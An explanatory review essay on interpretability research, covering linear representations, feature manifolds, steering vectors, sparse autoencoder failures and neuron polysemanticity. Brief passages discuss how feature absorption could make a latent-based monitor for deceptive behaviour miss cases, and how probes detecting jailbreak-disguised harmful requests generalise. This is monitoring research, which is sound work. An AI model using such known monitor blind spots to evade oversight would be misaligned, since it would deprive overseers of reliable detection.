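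Elhage and colleagues acknowledged that whether a representation is linear depends on what one takes the features to be. If the feature is "size of pet", the encoding of cats and dogs is perfectly linear. Testing the hypothesis therefore requires an independent idea of what the features are.

The theoretical case for linear representation rests on how easily layers can produce and read it. A neuron responds more strongly the better its input matches its weights, so its output scales with the feature's intensity. The next layer can pick out a linearly represented feature in a single step, whereas a nonlinear code may take several layers to read. Elhage and colleagues also expected separate directions to help networks generalise beyond their training examples.

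There is also plenty of empirical evidence. In word embeddings, the vector for "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen". Linear probes have recovered the truth of statements, the latitude and longitude of places, and the positions of pieces in models trained on the board game Othello. Adding a vector to a model's activations often changes its behaviour as intended, and SAEs, which assume that features add together, find many interpretable latents.

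Smith distinguishes a weak version of the hypothesis, in which some or many features are directions, from a strong version, in which all or nearly all of them are. This evidence supports the weak version well but the strong version much less, because researchers obtained it with methods that search for directions, such as linear probes, which cannot detect features that aren't linearly readable.

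### Weekdays on a circle

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, looked for features that need more than one dimension. They called a multidimensional feature irreducible if no rotation or shift splits it into parts that are statistically independent or never active together. A feature for latitude and longitude might split into independent parts, and one for dog breeds into parts that are never active together. Points on a circle can't be split either way, because each coordinate restricts the other and both are usually nonzero.

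"Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear" grouped sparse autoencoder latents with similar directions and examined the activations each group reconstructed. In GPT-2, it found the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century arranged in circles, in the right order. Among 1,000 groups, these three ranked 9th, 15th and 28th on a combined measure of irreducibility. It is unclear why the search found so few other interpretable features of this kind.

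To test whether models compute with the circles, the team asked them questions such as "What day is two days from Monday?" Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 correctly, and 125 of 144 similar questions about months. The researchers then moved the activation to another day's point on the circle and replaced the rest of it with an average. In early layers, this shifted the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation with one from a prompt about the other day. GPT-2 also has the circles but answered only 8 of the 49 questions correctly, about as many as guessing would get, so finding the circles in a model does not prove that it computes with them.

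Olah replied by dropping the requirement that features have one dimension. Each point on the circle lies on a ray from zero, and every point on the ray for Tuesday represents Tuesday, whatever its distance from zero. The circle is then a continuous family of one-dimensional features, and both claims still hold. Engels and colleagues accept that their circles are linear in this wider sense.

The widened hypothesis still rules out the day changing with the distance from zero. Engels and colleagues in effect tested this by moving Mistral's activation to points all over the disc, from the centre to twice the normal radius. They concluded from the model's answers that it encodes the day in the angle. They also found that "very early" and "very late" on a given day lie towards the neighbouring days, as expected of a continuous representation of time.

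Widening the definition makes features harder to count. If every ray is a feature, a two-dimensional circle contains infinitely many features, and superposition is trivially true. Engels and colleagues avoid this by counting the circle as one feature. They restate superposition as a sum of many sparse, irreducible, low-dimensional features in nearly perpendicular subspaces.

### Curved manifolds and a test for rays

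Researchers have since found many other curved arrangements, usually called feature manifolds. According to *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2026), a language model that has to decide where to break a line represents counts as positions along a rippled curve. The ripples keep different counts distinguishable without taking up many dimensions. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) reports that moving activations along curves of this kind, such as those for colour or temperature, changes a model's output smoothly. It places these manifolds outside the linear representation hypothesis, whereas Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2025) include manifolds in their statement of the hypothesis in *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling*.

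*How to Track Your Tangent Space* (Mackey, Rinderspacher and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to make the disagreement concrete. If features can vary freely in intensity, as along a ray from zero, then moving an activation directly towards or away from zero gives another activation that the model might produce. The activation vector therefore lies in its own tangent space, the set of directions in which one can move without leaving the manifold. On a circle centered at zero, the activation vector is instead perpendicular to the tangent. At the point (1, 0), for example, the vector is horizontal and the tangent is vertical. Projecting an activation onto its tangent space should therefore keep the parts made of rays and remove the circles.

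The method worked in a small network that used circles to add modulo 53 and also reconstructed a list of eight sparse numbers. With only the tangent part of its activations, the network reconstructed the numbers as well as before but added at chance level. With only the remainder, it added correctly but reconstructed the numbers badly. In three open language models with 3 to 7 billion parameters, most of the interpretable content was in the tangent part. But Mackey and colleagues measured that content with a tool that applies a linear map, which may favour linear content.

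They also describe a wider hypothesis, in which an activation is a sum of rays and curved manifolds. This goes further than Olah's revision, because the curves no longer have to shrink to zero as intensity falls. For the curved parts, the hypothesis drops the scaling claim and keeps only the claim that a few nearly perpendicular parts add up to the activation.

Even the assumption that features add together can fail. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) studied how language models represent the mean and standard deviation of a distribution. If these were separate features, one could predict the activation for any pair of values by adding a shift for the mean to a shift for the standard deviation. Predictions made this way, using one curve for each, did not match the real activations, although the simple interpolation method may partly explain the mismatch. One could still defend the assumption by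 treating the mean and standard deviation as a single two-dimensional feature. But if features are merged whenever they fail to add, no result can count against the assumption, and the whole activation could end up being treated as one feature. This defense is meaningful only if the number of dimensions a feature may have is fixed in advance.

### Onion codes

Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024), in *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, found a violation of the scaling claim that no one had built in on purpose. They trained gated recurrent networks, which read a sequence one token at a time and keep a single hidden vector, to memorise up to nine random tokens and repeat them. The smallest networks stored a token's position in the size of its vector. With made-up scaling factors, the sequence a, b, c would be

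h = e(a) + 0.1 e(b) + 0.01 e(c)

where e(a) is the vector for token a. The code resembles the digits of a number, in which a 7 means seventy or seven depending on its place. To read it, the network has to deal with the largest part first and peel off one layer after another, hence the name "onion".

The team tested three hypotheses by trying to replace tokens in the stored sequence. They first looked for a separate subspace for each position, then for one for each pair of neighbouring tokens. Finally, they tried adding a suitably scaled difference between two token vectors. The table shows the share of successful replacements for networks with different numbers of hidden units.

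| Hypothesis | 48 | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subspace for each position | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.18 | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| Subspace for each pair of tokens | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.54 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Onion code | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.94 |

The zeros are weaker evidence than they look, because the search for position subspaces assigned each dimension to at most one position. It would therefore have missed positions with overlapping subspaces, which we would expect under superposition. The onion intervention's success in more than 80% of cases in the smallest networks is stronger evidence.

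An onion code is still a sum, but scaling a vector does not change the strength of a feature, because 0.1 e(b) means "b in second place" and not "weakly b". Restricting the hypothesis to networks with enough room would fit the finding that the larger ones learned linear subspaces, but it is awkward for the theory of superposition, which is meant to explain what networks do when they are short of room. Even the restricted hypothesis would be wrong if a large language model turned out to rely on onion codes.

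### One vector, four tasks

Engels's circles and Csordás's onions are both compatible with the view that ordinary steering of language models works linearly. Hewitt (2026) argues directly against this view in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*. Hewitt used gradient descent to find a single vector that, when added at four different strengths, steers a language model towards four different tasks, with only one task at each strength. One of these tasks is writing with negative sentiment. In a second experiment, two vectors each steer towards a different task, but their sum steers towards an unrelated third.

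Later layers need nothing exotic to respond like this. Let α be the strength of the added vector, and suppose three neurons read it with different biases:

ReLU(α − 1) − 2 ReLU(α − 2) + ReLU(α − 3)

The result is 0 up to α = 1, rises to 1 at α = 2, and is 0 again from α = 3 onwards. A few such combinations could trigger a different behaviour at each strength. (This illustrates how the effect is possible and is not Hewitt's account of the mechanism.)

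An obvious objection is that a vector found by optimisation isn't a feature, because the model may never produce it on ordinary text. Large added vectors can also push activations outside their normal range, a criticism of linear steering that *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering Through Angle* reports. Hewitt answers that the usual alternatives, such as SAE directions or differences between average activations, are no more natural. He asks anyone who disagrees to define "natural" in a way that excludes the counterexamples.

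The reply is partly right. The hypothesis describes how a model encodes features, while Hewitt shows how a model reacts to vectors added from outside. That result doesn't show that any model stores cats and dogs at different strengths along one direction. But successful steering is a large part of the evidence for the hypothesis, and its defenders can't count steering as evidence only when it works linearly. If they limit the claim to naturally occurring activations, it still rules out a natural direction whose meaning changes with magnitude, but it no longer predicts what an intervention will do.

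A vector that steers a model towards a concept may not represent that concept. In *Behavior Is Not Representation*, Shukla took steering vectors for 950 concepts in Gemma-2-2B-IT, a small open model, and broke them down into SAE latents. The latent for the intended concept was among the top 20 in at most 0.4% of cases, no better than chance. Either the steering vectors or the SAE could be at fault, so the result counts against assuming that the two agree, but not against linear representation itself.

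### Smith's case against the strong feature hypothesis

Smith, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, objects to combining the strong version of the linear representation hypothesis with the assumption that a person can understand each direction on its own. Together, the two imply that a long enough list of features would completely describe the model.

A program may contain a variable that counts how many times a loop has run. The count matters to the computation but doesn't correspond to anything in the input or output, so looking at the texts that activate it would reveal little. Smith also argues that a direction's meaning depends on how the network uses it, and that this use can vary. In small Pythia models, some latents encoded whether a noun was singular or plural in one grammatical circuit, although their strongest activations across the whole dataset suggested something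 more specific.

The most far-reaching objection comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who argued that a system can have knowledge without representing it explicitly. A chess player might look up a stored rule for how knights move, but something must then apply the rule, and if that takes another stored rule, the explanation never ends. At some point the system must behave in the right way without consulting another rule. Smith later concluded that this regress refutes any version of the hypothesis that explains understanding a concept by saying that its feature is active, and wrote that the title would have been better with "is wrong" in place of "could be wrong".

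The definition can also be widened here to count any intermediate variable as a feature, whether or not people understand it. The loop counter then qualifies. Smith calls vaguer definitions of this sort a common way to rescue the hypothesis, but this one leaves the hypothesis falsifiable, since a mechanism that cannot be described in terms of directions would refute it. The wider definition still cannot restore the complete description. The knowledge of how a knight moves may exist only in the weights that turn one set of activations into the next, in which case no list of features would include it.

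## Whether sparse autoencoders recover a model's own units

Smith's objection concerns what any list of features would leave out. SAEs raise the more immediate question of whether the features they do list are correct. Researchers have claimed that people can understand latents, that the model computes with them, and that they are useful for practical tasks. People have often taken evidence for one of these claims as evidence for the others, but a latent can be easy to understand even if the model doesn't use it, and a model's real units might have little practical use. When an SAE fails, the superposition hypothesis may be wrong, features may not be directions, or the problem may only be how researchers train SAEs.

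### Readable latents in random networks

When Bricken and colleagues shuffled the weights of their one-layer transformer, the SAE's latents became much poorer. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, found that this reassuring contrast fades in larger models. They trained top-k SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of those models with random weights. A language model described 100 latents from each SAE, then used each description to judge whether the tokens marked in a text were the ones that activated the latent. The random copies of the smallest models scored lower than the trained versions, but for Pythia-6.9B the scores of the two versions overlapped.

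Scores fell to near chance only in a control that gave a token a new random vector each time it occurred. This suggests that SAEs score well on random networks because even these usually turn the same token into similar activations, so an SAE can find a latent for that token, which is very easy to describe. Pythia's vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens is also far larger than the number of dimensions in its residual stream, so the token vectors overlap even before training. Heap and colleagues accept that an SAE may be describing a random network correctly. But they found that latents in later layers fired on a wider variety of tokens in trained models than in random ones, where they stayed tied to one or a few.

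This undermines the use of readability scores as evidence that an SAE has found something the model learned, but it doesn't count against superposition or linear representation.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) places the result in a wider pattern. Its title refers to a 2009 study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found "significant" brain activity because they had not corrected for the number of tests. In a similar example from the paper, a simple probe predicted the sentiment of 300 film-review sentences better than chance from the activations of a language model with random weights. The paper recommends also running every interpretability method on a randomised network and reporting only what exceeds that baseline. It calls this a low bar, because a result can exceed the baseline and still be one of several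 incompatible explanations that fit the same activations equally well, a problem statisticians call non-identifiability.

Researchers have also randomised the dictionary instead of the model. Shi and colleagues report a 2026 study by Korznikov and colleagues in which SAEs whose directions barely moved from their random starting points scored close to fully trained ones on several common evaluations. A good score on those evaluations is therefore weak evidence that training found the right directions.

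### The latent that skipped "short"

A latent's description can be accurate for most of its activations and still fail on particular inputs. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, studied this using an unambiguous property, the first letter of a word. They gave Google's Gemma-2-2B prompts such as "tartan has the first letter: T" and trained a linear probe for each letter on the model's activations. Then they looked for matching latents in Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for the same family of models.

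One SAE had a latent that seemed to mean "starts with S". It fired on most such words but not on "short", although the probe classified that word correctly and the model could spell it. A second latent, which responded to forms of the word "short", fired instead. Its direction was only about a fifth as similar to the probe for S as the first latent's, but it fired about five times as strongly, so it added a similar amount of "starts with S" to the residual stream. Removing the second latent badly damaged the model's ability to name the letter, but removing only the part of it that did not lie along the probe had no significant effect. The second latent had replaced the "starts with S" latent for this one word, which Chanin and colleagues call feature absorption.

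The sparsity penalty explains why an SAE would learn this. Let u be the direction for "starts with S" and v the direction for "short", both of length 1 and perpendicular. The word "short" then has the activation u + v. An SAE with one latent for each direction needs both, each with a value of 1, for a total penalty of 2. An SAE that replaces v with the combined direction (u + v)/√2 needs only that latent, with a value of √2, or about 1.41. For the "starts with S" latent to stay silent on "short", its encoder only has to subtract one reading from the other:

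ReLU(u · h − v · h)

This gives 1 for "sun", where h = u, and 0 for "short", where h = u + v. The reconstruction is perfect in both cases, so the loss is lower for the version with a hole. Training a top-k SAE favours the same version, because the combined latent uses one of the k places instead of two.

The saving depends on "starts with S" being present whenever "short" is. In a toy test, Chanin and colleagues used four features with perpendicular directions in a 50-dimensional space, and an SAE with four latents. When the features were independent, the SAE recovered all four. When one feature could be active only together with another, absorption appeared in that pair, but the SAE still recovered the other two features.

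The toy experiment had only four features in 50 dimensions, so it involved no superposition, and the researchers had made the features linear themselves. The absorption it produced is therefore a fault of the training objective alone. The fault is still serious, because hierarchies of general and specific features are very common in language. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, with more in wider and sparser ones, and they consider their measure an underestimate. Someone who used a latent to monitor for deceptive behaviour would miss the cases that a more specific latent had absorbed.

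Feature splitting differs from absorption in that several narrower latents in a larger SAE replace a broad latent from a smaller one. One Gemma Scope SAE had separate latents for words starting with "L" and with "l". Splitting does less harm than absorption because both parts are easy to find, and a classifier that combines them recovers the general property. But it raises the question of which level of detail the model itself uses.

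### Dictionaries of different sizes

If SAEs were converging on a model's real features, the features they find should eventually stop changing as their dictionaries grow. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested whether SAEs find a set of units that is unique, complete and impossible to break down further. They compared eight SAEs for the same layer of GPT-2 small, each with between 768 and 98,304 latents.

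Their method, called stitching, inserts single latents from a larger SAE into a smaller one. If the reconstruction improves, the latent carries information that the smaller SAE lacked. If it gets worse, the smaller SAE already represented that information, which is now included twice. Latents with a cosine similarity below 0.7 to every latent in the smaller SAE tended to improve the reconstruction. When the two smallest SAEs were compared, 657 of the larger one's 1,536 latents fell below that threshold. One of them fired on the phrase "make sure". The smaller SAE had no corresponding latent, and its reconstructions were considerably worse on text where this one was active.

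Small dictionaries are incomplete, as one would expect if the model has far more features than a small SAE has latents. But some latents in large dictionaries look like combinations of smaller ones. To examine these, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the decoder directions of an SAE with 49,152 latents, treating each direction as an activation vector. This "meta-SAE" broke the latent for Albert Einstein into parts for scientists, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words that start with a capital E. In a test on 1,000 latents, a language model given only the descriptions of a latent's parts picked the right latent from five candidates 73% of the time.

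Smith's coloured shapes show why the sparsity penalty would produce such combinations even in a model that stores only their parts. The penalty may not fully explain them, though. The meta-SAE accounted for only 55% of the variation in the decoder directions, and a model that stores facts about Einstein in particular might well need a unit for him. Similarity between directions cannot establish whether it has one. That would require intervening on the supposed parts and checking whether the model still treats the result as Einstein. Leask and colleagues are unsure whether a unique set of units exists. If it doesn't, it is wrong to describe a model as a flat list of features, but the features could still be linear and share dimensions.

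### Different random seeds

If an SAE recovers a model's own units, the random seed that sets its initial weights should not affect which latents it learns. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of top-k SAEs that differed only in their random seed and saw the same data in the same order. They paired the latents to maximize overall similarity, and counted a latent as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with those of the same partner. On an MLP layer of Pythia-160M, the two SAEs shared 42% of their latents. With a larger dictionary on Llama 3 8B, they shared 30%.

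Even with nine SAEs trained on the Pythia layer from different seeds, about 35% of the latents in a given SAE had no counterpart in any of the others. Many of these latents were interpretable. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its closest match in another SAE had a similarity of 0.10. A convincing description of a latent therefore does not guarantee that a second training run would find it.

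Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, examined what the unstable latents are. They trained 96 top-k SAEs, each with 16,384 latents, on a middle layer of GPT-2 and measured how often each latent of one SAE reappeared in the others, comparing only decoder directions. About 52% reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% in at most 5%. These figures are more encouraging than Paulo and Belrose's, but they aren't directly comparable because the model, layer, dictionary size and matching rule all differ.

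Removing a set of stable latents damaged both the reconstruction and the model's predictions far more than removing four times as many unstable ones. The team chose that ratio because unstable latents fire less often. Descriptions of unstable latents mentioned word fragments much more often than descriptions of stable ones (39% against 11%).

Stability is also better than readability at distinguishing a trained model from a random one. When the team trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, the latents could still get high readability scores, but the share of stable ones fell sharply. Stable latents are therefore more likely than the others to reflect something the model learned. They could still share a systematic error, since training favors absorbing "starts with S" into "short" in every run.

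The unstable latents' individual directions changed from run to run, but together they lay in much the same part of the activation space each time, so they are not simply noise. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this with artificial data in 32 dimensions, where 80 features had unrelated directions and another 20 all lay in a single plane. The SAEs recovered the 80 almost perfectly, while latents for the other 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time. When two of the 20 are active together, their sum is a point in the plane that many other pairs could also have produced. The set of directions an SAE learns to cover the plane therefore depends on its starting point.

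This is the non-identifiability that *The Dead Salmons* describes, and the training objective causes part of it. SAEs with an L1 penalty had 81% stable latents and almost no unstable ones, although they explained less of the variance in the activations than top-k SAEs (83% against 89%). More training reduced the unstable share, but it levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens. Some instability would also be expected if a model has features with more than one dimension, such as the circle of weekdays, because the SAE must cover each with several separate directions. That would be evidence against the assumption that every feature is a single direction, but not against superposition. The artificial data show that a shared plane is enough to cause the instability, but not that it is the cause in GPT-2.

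### What the reconstruction leaves out

If the latents of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) were the model's own units, replacing a layer's activations with the sum of those latents should change the model's output little. When Gao and colleagues tested this on GPT-4, the SAE's reconstruction preserved 98.2% of the layer's contribution to lowering the loss, but the resulting loss matched that of a model trained with only a tenth of the compute. As a hypothetical example, suppose that a model's loss is 2.0, that deleting the layer's activations raises it to 12.0, and that using the reconstruction raises it to 2.2. The reconstruction has then preserved 98% of the difference. But if a tenfold increase in training compute lowers the loss by about a tenth, the model would have reached a loss of 2.2 with roughly a tenth of its training compute.

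The GPT-4 estimate dates from June 2024 and concerns one SAE on one model, so it is a poor guide to the losses of current tools. But even a small rise in loss can matter, because rare knowledge and fine distinctions take a great deal of training to learn and may have very little effect on the average loss.

The reconstruction error of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) has several causes, and not all of them count against the theory that features are linear. *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Riggs and Tegmark, 2024) divided the error of SAEs for a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model into absent features, linear error and nonlinear error. Features are absent because the dictionary is too small. Nonlinear error could be evidence against linear features, since it might come from structure that no sum of directions captures, but some of it comes from the weakness of the SAE's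 encoder. The total error therefore can't be used as evidence against the theory without first subtracting the encoder's mistakes.

### Probes built from latents

An SAE could miss the model's true units and still be a good tool. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) considered probing a fair test of usefulness because a few meaningful latents should work better than thousands of raw activations when data are scarce or unreliable. They collected 113 classification tasks, such as recognising front-page headlines, and ran them on Gemma-2-9B. For each SAE probe, they picked the 16 or 128 latents that differed most between the two classes and fitted a logistic regression to them. They compared these probes with five standard methods applied to the raw activations.

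The comparison imitated a practitioner who tries every available method, keeps the one that does best on validation data, and tests it on new examples. Adding SAE probes to the methods did not improve overall performance with plentiful data, few examples or unbalanced classes. With wrong labels, validation data cannot be trusted, so the researchers compared an SAE probe directly with logistic regression and again found no advantage. SAE probes beat the ordinary methods on only 2.2% of the datasets.

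They also generalised worse to unfamiliar data. A single latent scored 0.99 at detecting the phrase "living room" in English, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. It scored 0.64 on French translations because it did not fire on the French phrase. However, the Golden Gate Bridge latent in Claude 3 Sonnet responded to several languages, so not every latent has this flaw.

Some of the SAE probes' apparent successes came from comparison with weak baselines. When SAE probes could use the whole text and ordinary probes only the last token, the SAE probes won 19.6% of the time. This fell to 8.7% against a better ordinary probe that also used the whole text. A more interesting success involved a latent for ungrammatical text that disagreed with many labels in a well-known grammar dataset. On inspection, the labels were often wrong. The latent did considerably better than logistic regression on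 the mislabelled sentences, although logistic regression could also reveal the problem.

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a similar result in *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks* (March 2025), which was one reason the team then gave SAE research a lower priority. They trained probes to recognise harmful requests to a chat model and tested them on requests including some disguised with jailbreaks that had not appeared in training. Ordinary linear probes were nearly perfect even on the new jailbreaks. A probe using a single SAE latent could not fit the training data, while probes using about 20 latents could fit it but did distinctly worse than the ordinary probes on the new jailbreaks. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed about half the gap.

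The DeepMind team considered the possibility that the model has no single concept of harmful intent, in which case the linear probe was combining many other concepts and the SAE was working as intended. Another of their results makes this less plausible as a full explanation. A linear probe trained on the SAE's reconstruction, which uses every latent, also did significantly worse on the new jailbreaks. If the SAE had captured all the concepts involved, this probe should have done just as well as one trained on the original activations, so some of the relevant information was evidently in the part that the SAE failed to reconstruct.

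Both studies count against SAEs but not against the view that models represent features linearly, since the method that beat SAEs also uses a direction in activation space. Neither study bears on superposition or proves that latents are the wrong units. A probe trained on labels can use whatever happens to predict them, and Kantamneni and colleagues concede that even a model's true features might give only a slight advantage on such tasks.

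### Steering and the 2026 reply

Simple methods steered language models better than SAEs did on AxBench, a benchmark that Wu and colleagues introduced in 2025. Until then, steering had looked like a strength of SAEs. The benchmark uses a language model to rate whether each steered answer is fluent, follows the instruction and includes the intended concept. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) suspected that many latents had failed because their labels were wrong. The labels came from Neuronpedia, a website that publishes automatically written descriptions of latents.

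They matched latents to users' tags on posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. A latent that fired mainly in posts tagged "baseball" received that label. They kept the 50 best matches and chose a separate steering strength for each latent, whereas Wu and colleagues had used one strength for all. On several of the sites, steering Gemma-2-9B with these latents scored about as high as the benchmark's reference result for LoRA, a method that trains a small set of extra weights. Asking the model to mention the concept still scored higher.

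The tie with LoRA probably overstates how well the SAEs did, because the LoRA score came from the original benchmark, whose labels were less straightforward. Prompting also scored higher with the new labels. But the better labels did more than make the task easier. When the raters considered only whether the concept appeared in the answer, most of the gap between latents and prompting closed. A good part of the earlier failure therefore came from the labels, and the directions had more reliable effects than they had appeared to in AxBench.

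The reply also tests something different. AxBench started from a latent and its published label, whereas Jørgensen and Hansen searched through many latents for the ones that best matched a tag. Their results support using labelled data to pick out good directions from an SAE, but give less support to using an SAE to discover concepts nobody thought to label.

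## Whether superposition explains polysemantic neurons

Researchers turned to SAEs largely because they believed that superposition makes neurons unreadable. That belief is an inference from toy models, where sparse features and a shortage of dimensions produce superposition, and with it polysemantic neurons. Real networks appear to meet the same conditions, so superposition is probably why their neurons look polysemantic too.

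The superposition explanation assumed that a layer has more features than neurons, which nobody could show because nobody could count a layer's features. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) argues that a network with more features to represent than neurons has to compress them. Bricken and colleagues split the 512 neurons of their small transformer into a larger number of latents because they believed the layer probably held more features than neurons.

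A layer that represents more features than it has neurons must have some neurons that respond to several features, but a layer can also have such neurons without representing more features than it has neurons. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* therefore distinguishes polysemantic neurons, which researchers observe, from superposition, which is one possible explanation for them. Feature directions that are rotated relative to the neuron axes, chance differences in the starting weights, and the next-token loss can each produce a polysemantic neuron without superposition. The inference from polysemantic neurons to superposition fails if another explanation fits the same neurons better, or if the neurons are less polysemantic than researchers thought. Several studies from 2026 argue that one or both of these conditions hold.

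### InceptionV1 revisited

Nick Cammarata, now at the interpretability company Goodfire, thinks he and Chris Olah misread the car circuit they found in 2019. They had thought the network stored the car feature in dog neurons so that later neurons could recover it. If so, some later neuron should combine the dog neurons with weights that pick out cars. Cammarata reports that no neuron does this, and that he knows of no other published circuit of this kind. He now regards the circuit as ordinary composition, in which a network builds later detectors out of earlier ones. This is a good reason to drop the example, because storing a feature that no neuron recovers would not help the network, but it leaves open whether InceptionV1 uses superposition elsewhere.

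Almost none of the neurons in the last layer of the original InceptionV1 were easy to interpret. Cammarata blames problems in the architecture, which made the later layers overflow, and weak interpretability tools, which made those layers look worse than they were. He also retrained the network with the same model size and training data, adding architectural improvements that other researchers had since developed to help deep layers learn, and found 99–100% of the last layer's neurons easy to interpret.

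This is stronger evidence than the reinterpretation of the car circuit. If the data and the number of neurons had forced unrelated features to share neurons, the sharing should have survived the retraining. But the new architecture may have changed how many features the last layer needs, and nobody has counted them. The last layer is also a favourable place to find neurons that unrelated features don't share, because the original network has 1,024 channels there and about 1,000 classes to distinguish.

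Cammarata's other versions provide a partial answer, since they span a 300-fold range in size and he found all of them broadly readable. Neurons in the smaller versions covered coarser concepts, such as one car neuron for many kinds of car, while the larger versions had several neurons for particular kinds. When the toy networks ran out of room, they instead dropped some features and made others share. But in most of those experiments the features were independent numbers, and the loss measured the error on each one separately. A network that has to restore 20 unrelated numbers can't replace them with a broader category, as an image network can when it detects a car without distinguishing which kind.

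Earlier work on image models gives less support for treating single neurons as features. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) applied SAEs to the original network's early layers. The SAEs found curve detectors that no single neuron showed, and these filled gaps in the known set of orientations. They also split some polysemantic neurons into simpler parts. These results conflict with Cammarata's claim that even the original network was not tangled, but not with his result for the retrained last layer. However, SAEs can also split what is a single feature in the model, so the extra detectors need a causal test.

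*Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* reports that in AlexNet, an older image classifier, principal components gave more complete and more understandable explanations than neurons. This is evidence against neurons as the right axes, but it doesn't support superposition. Principal components are perpendicular and can't outnumber the dimensions, so their success would be consistent with a rotation of the axes, as in the 45-degree example.

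### Recursive generalization

Cammarata attributes most of the apparent mixing that remains to recursive generalization, in which a neuron learns one trigger during training and then adds neighbouring ones. One neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last triggers would call the neuron polysemantic. Cammarata and others had described the idea in a 2021 paper on neurons that respond to both images and text, but they had not observed how the neurons developed during training. When he later retrained the original InceptionV1 architecture, he tracked the least interpretable neurons he could find and saw them begin responding to neighbouring triggers.

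The two explanations make different predictions about which things share a neuron. Superposition mainly requires that the things rarely occur together, so cats and cars could share a neuron as easily as any other such pair. If recursive generalization is the cause, a chain of small steps should connect them, and those steps should appear in order in earlier versions of the network.

However, chains between a neuron's triggers are easy to find after the fact, because people are good at linking arbitrary concepts. The more intermediate steps one allows, the weaker the evidence from a link. A fairer test would compare the chains for real neurons with those the same judge finds for randomly paired concepts, or ask someone to predict a neuron's next trigger before it appears. Even a clear link between two triggers wouldn't rule out superposition, because related features can be in superposition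 too. Toy networks with too little room for co-occurring features represented them in neighbouring directions.

How researchers should study a layer also depends on why its features share neurons. If the sharing is arbitrary, they have to separate the features first, usually by training a second model such as a sparse autoencoder (SAE). They can study a neuron directly if its mix of features reflects how it developed during training, and treat the features that developed from earlier ones as part of what it learned.

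### Neurons in current language models

Many current language models use a gated neuron, which takes two readings of the residual stream x and multiplies them:

a = SiLU(g · x) × (u · x)

SiLU is a smooth variant of ReLU, and g and u are learned weights. The neuron then multiplies a fixed vector w by a and adds the result to the stream. The second reading can be negative, so the neuron can add a large positive or negative multiple of w. Cammarata calls the two signs the neuron's poles and assesses them separately.

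In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model, he and his colleagues estimated that about 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and they did not yet understand 2–4%. Earlier results were much lower. Bricken and colleagues' median neuron scored 0 in 2023, and an automated study at OpenAI that year, which Cammarata started, found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. But the models, tools and criteria all changed, so the difference doesn't measure how much cleaner neurons have become.

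Cammarata's method counts each pole separately, so a neuron whose positive pole responds to one thing and whose negative pole responds to something unrelated counts as two clean poles. This is the toy model's pair of opposites, the simplest form of superposition. A layer of such neurons would hold twice as many features as neurons and could still get a perfect score. The 90% figure is therefore evidence against arbitrary mixtures of many features, but it can't rule out this kind of sharing unless the two poles of a neuron usually respond to related things.

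*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), which Cammarata co-wrote, provides the measurements to go with his essay. The team studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which each MLP layer consists of many small networks called experts and a router sends each token to a few of them. When the team set the weakest 92.2% of the activations in the chosen experts to zero on every token, the model's loss rose by 2.9%.

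A 2.9% rise in loss is modest but not negligible. If a tenfold increase in training compute lowers a model's loss by about a tenth, the rise is equivalent to losing nearly half the compute. Still, if the weaker activations contribute little to the model's predictions, the SoLU study's warning about judging neurons by their strongest activations matters less.

Sparse activity does not rule out superposition, though. In the toy network with ten features on five neurons, an input with one active feature activates two neurons, and deleting the other three does not hurt performance on that input. Yet each neuron helps represent four features. To distinguish this case from one where each neuron represents a single feature, one has to count the features each neuron helps represent across all inputs.

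Tigges and colleagues traced which earlier neurons drive a neuron's activation on a given input and which later neurons use its output. They grouped similar patterns into "modes". A neuron in the toy network would have four modes. In Qwen, most neurons had a single mode, or one that accounted for nearly all of the neuron's causal effect. One neuron for Colorado also had a rare mode for tornadoes. The researchers accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic, but found that these had only a few modes.

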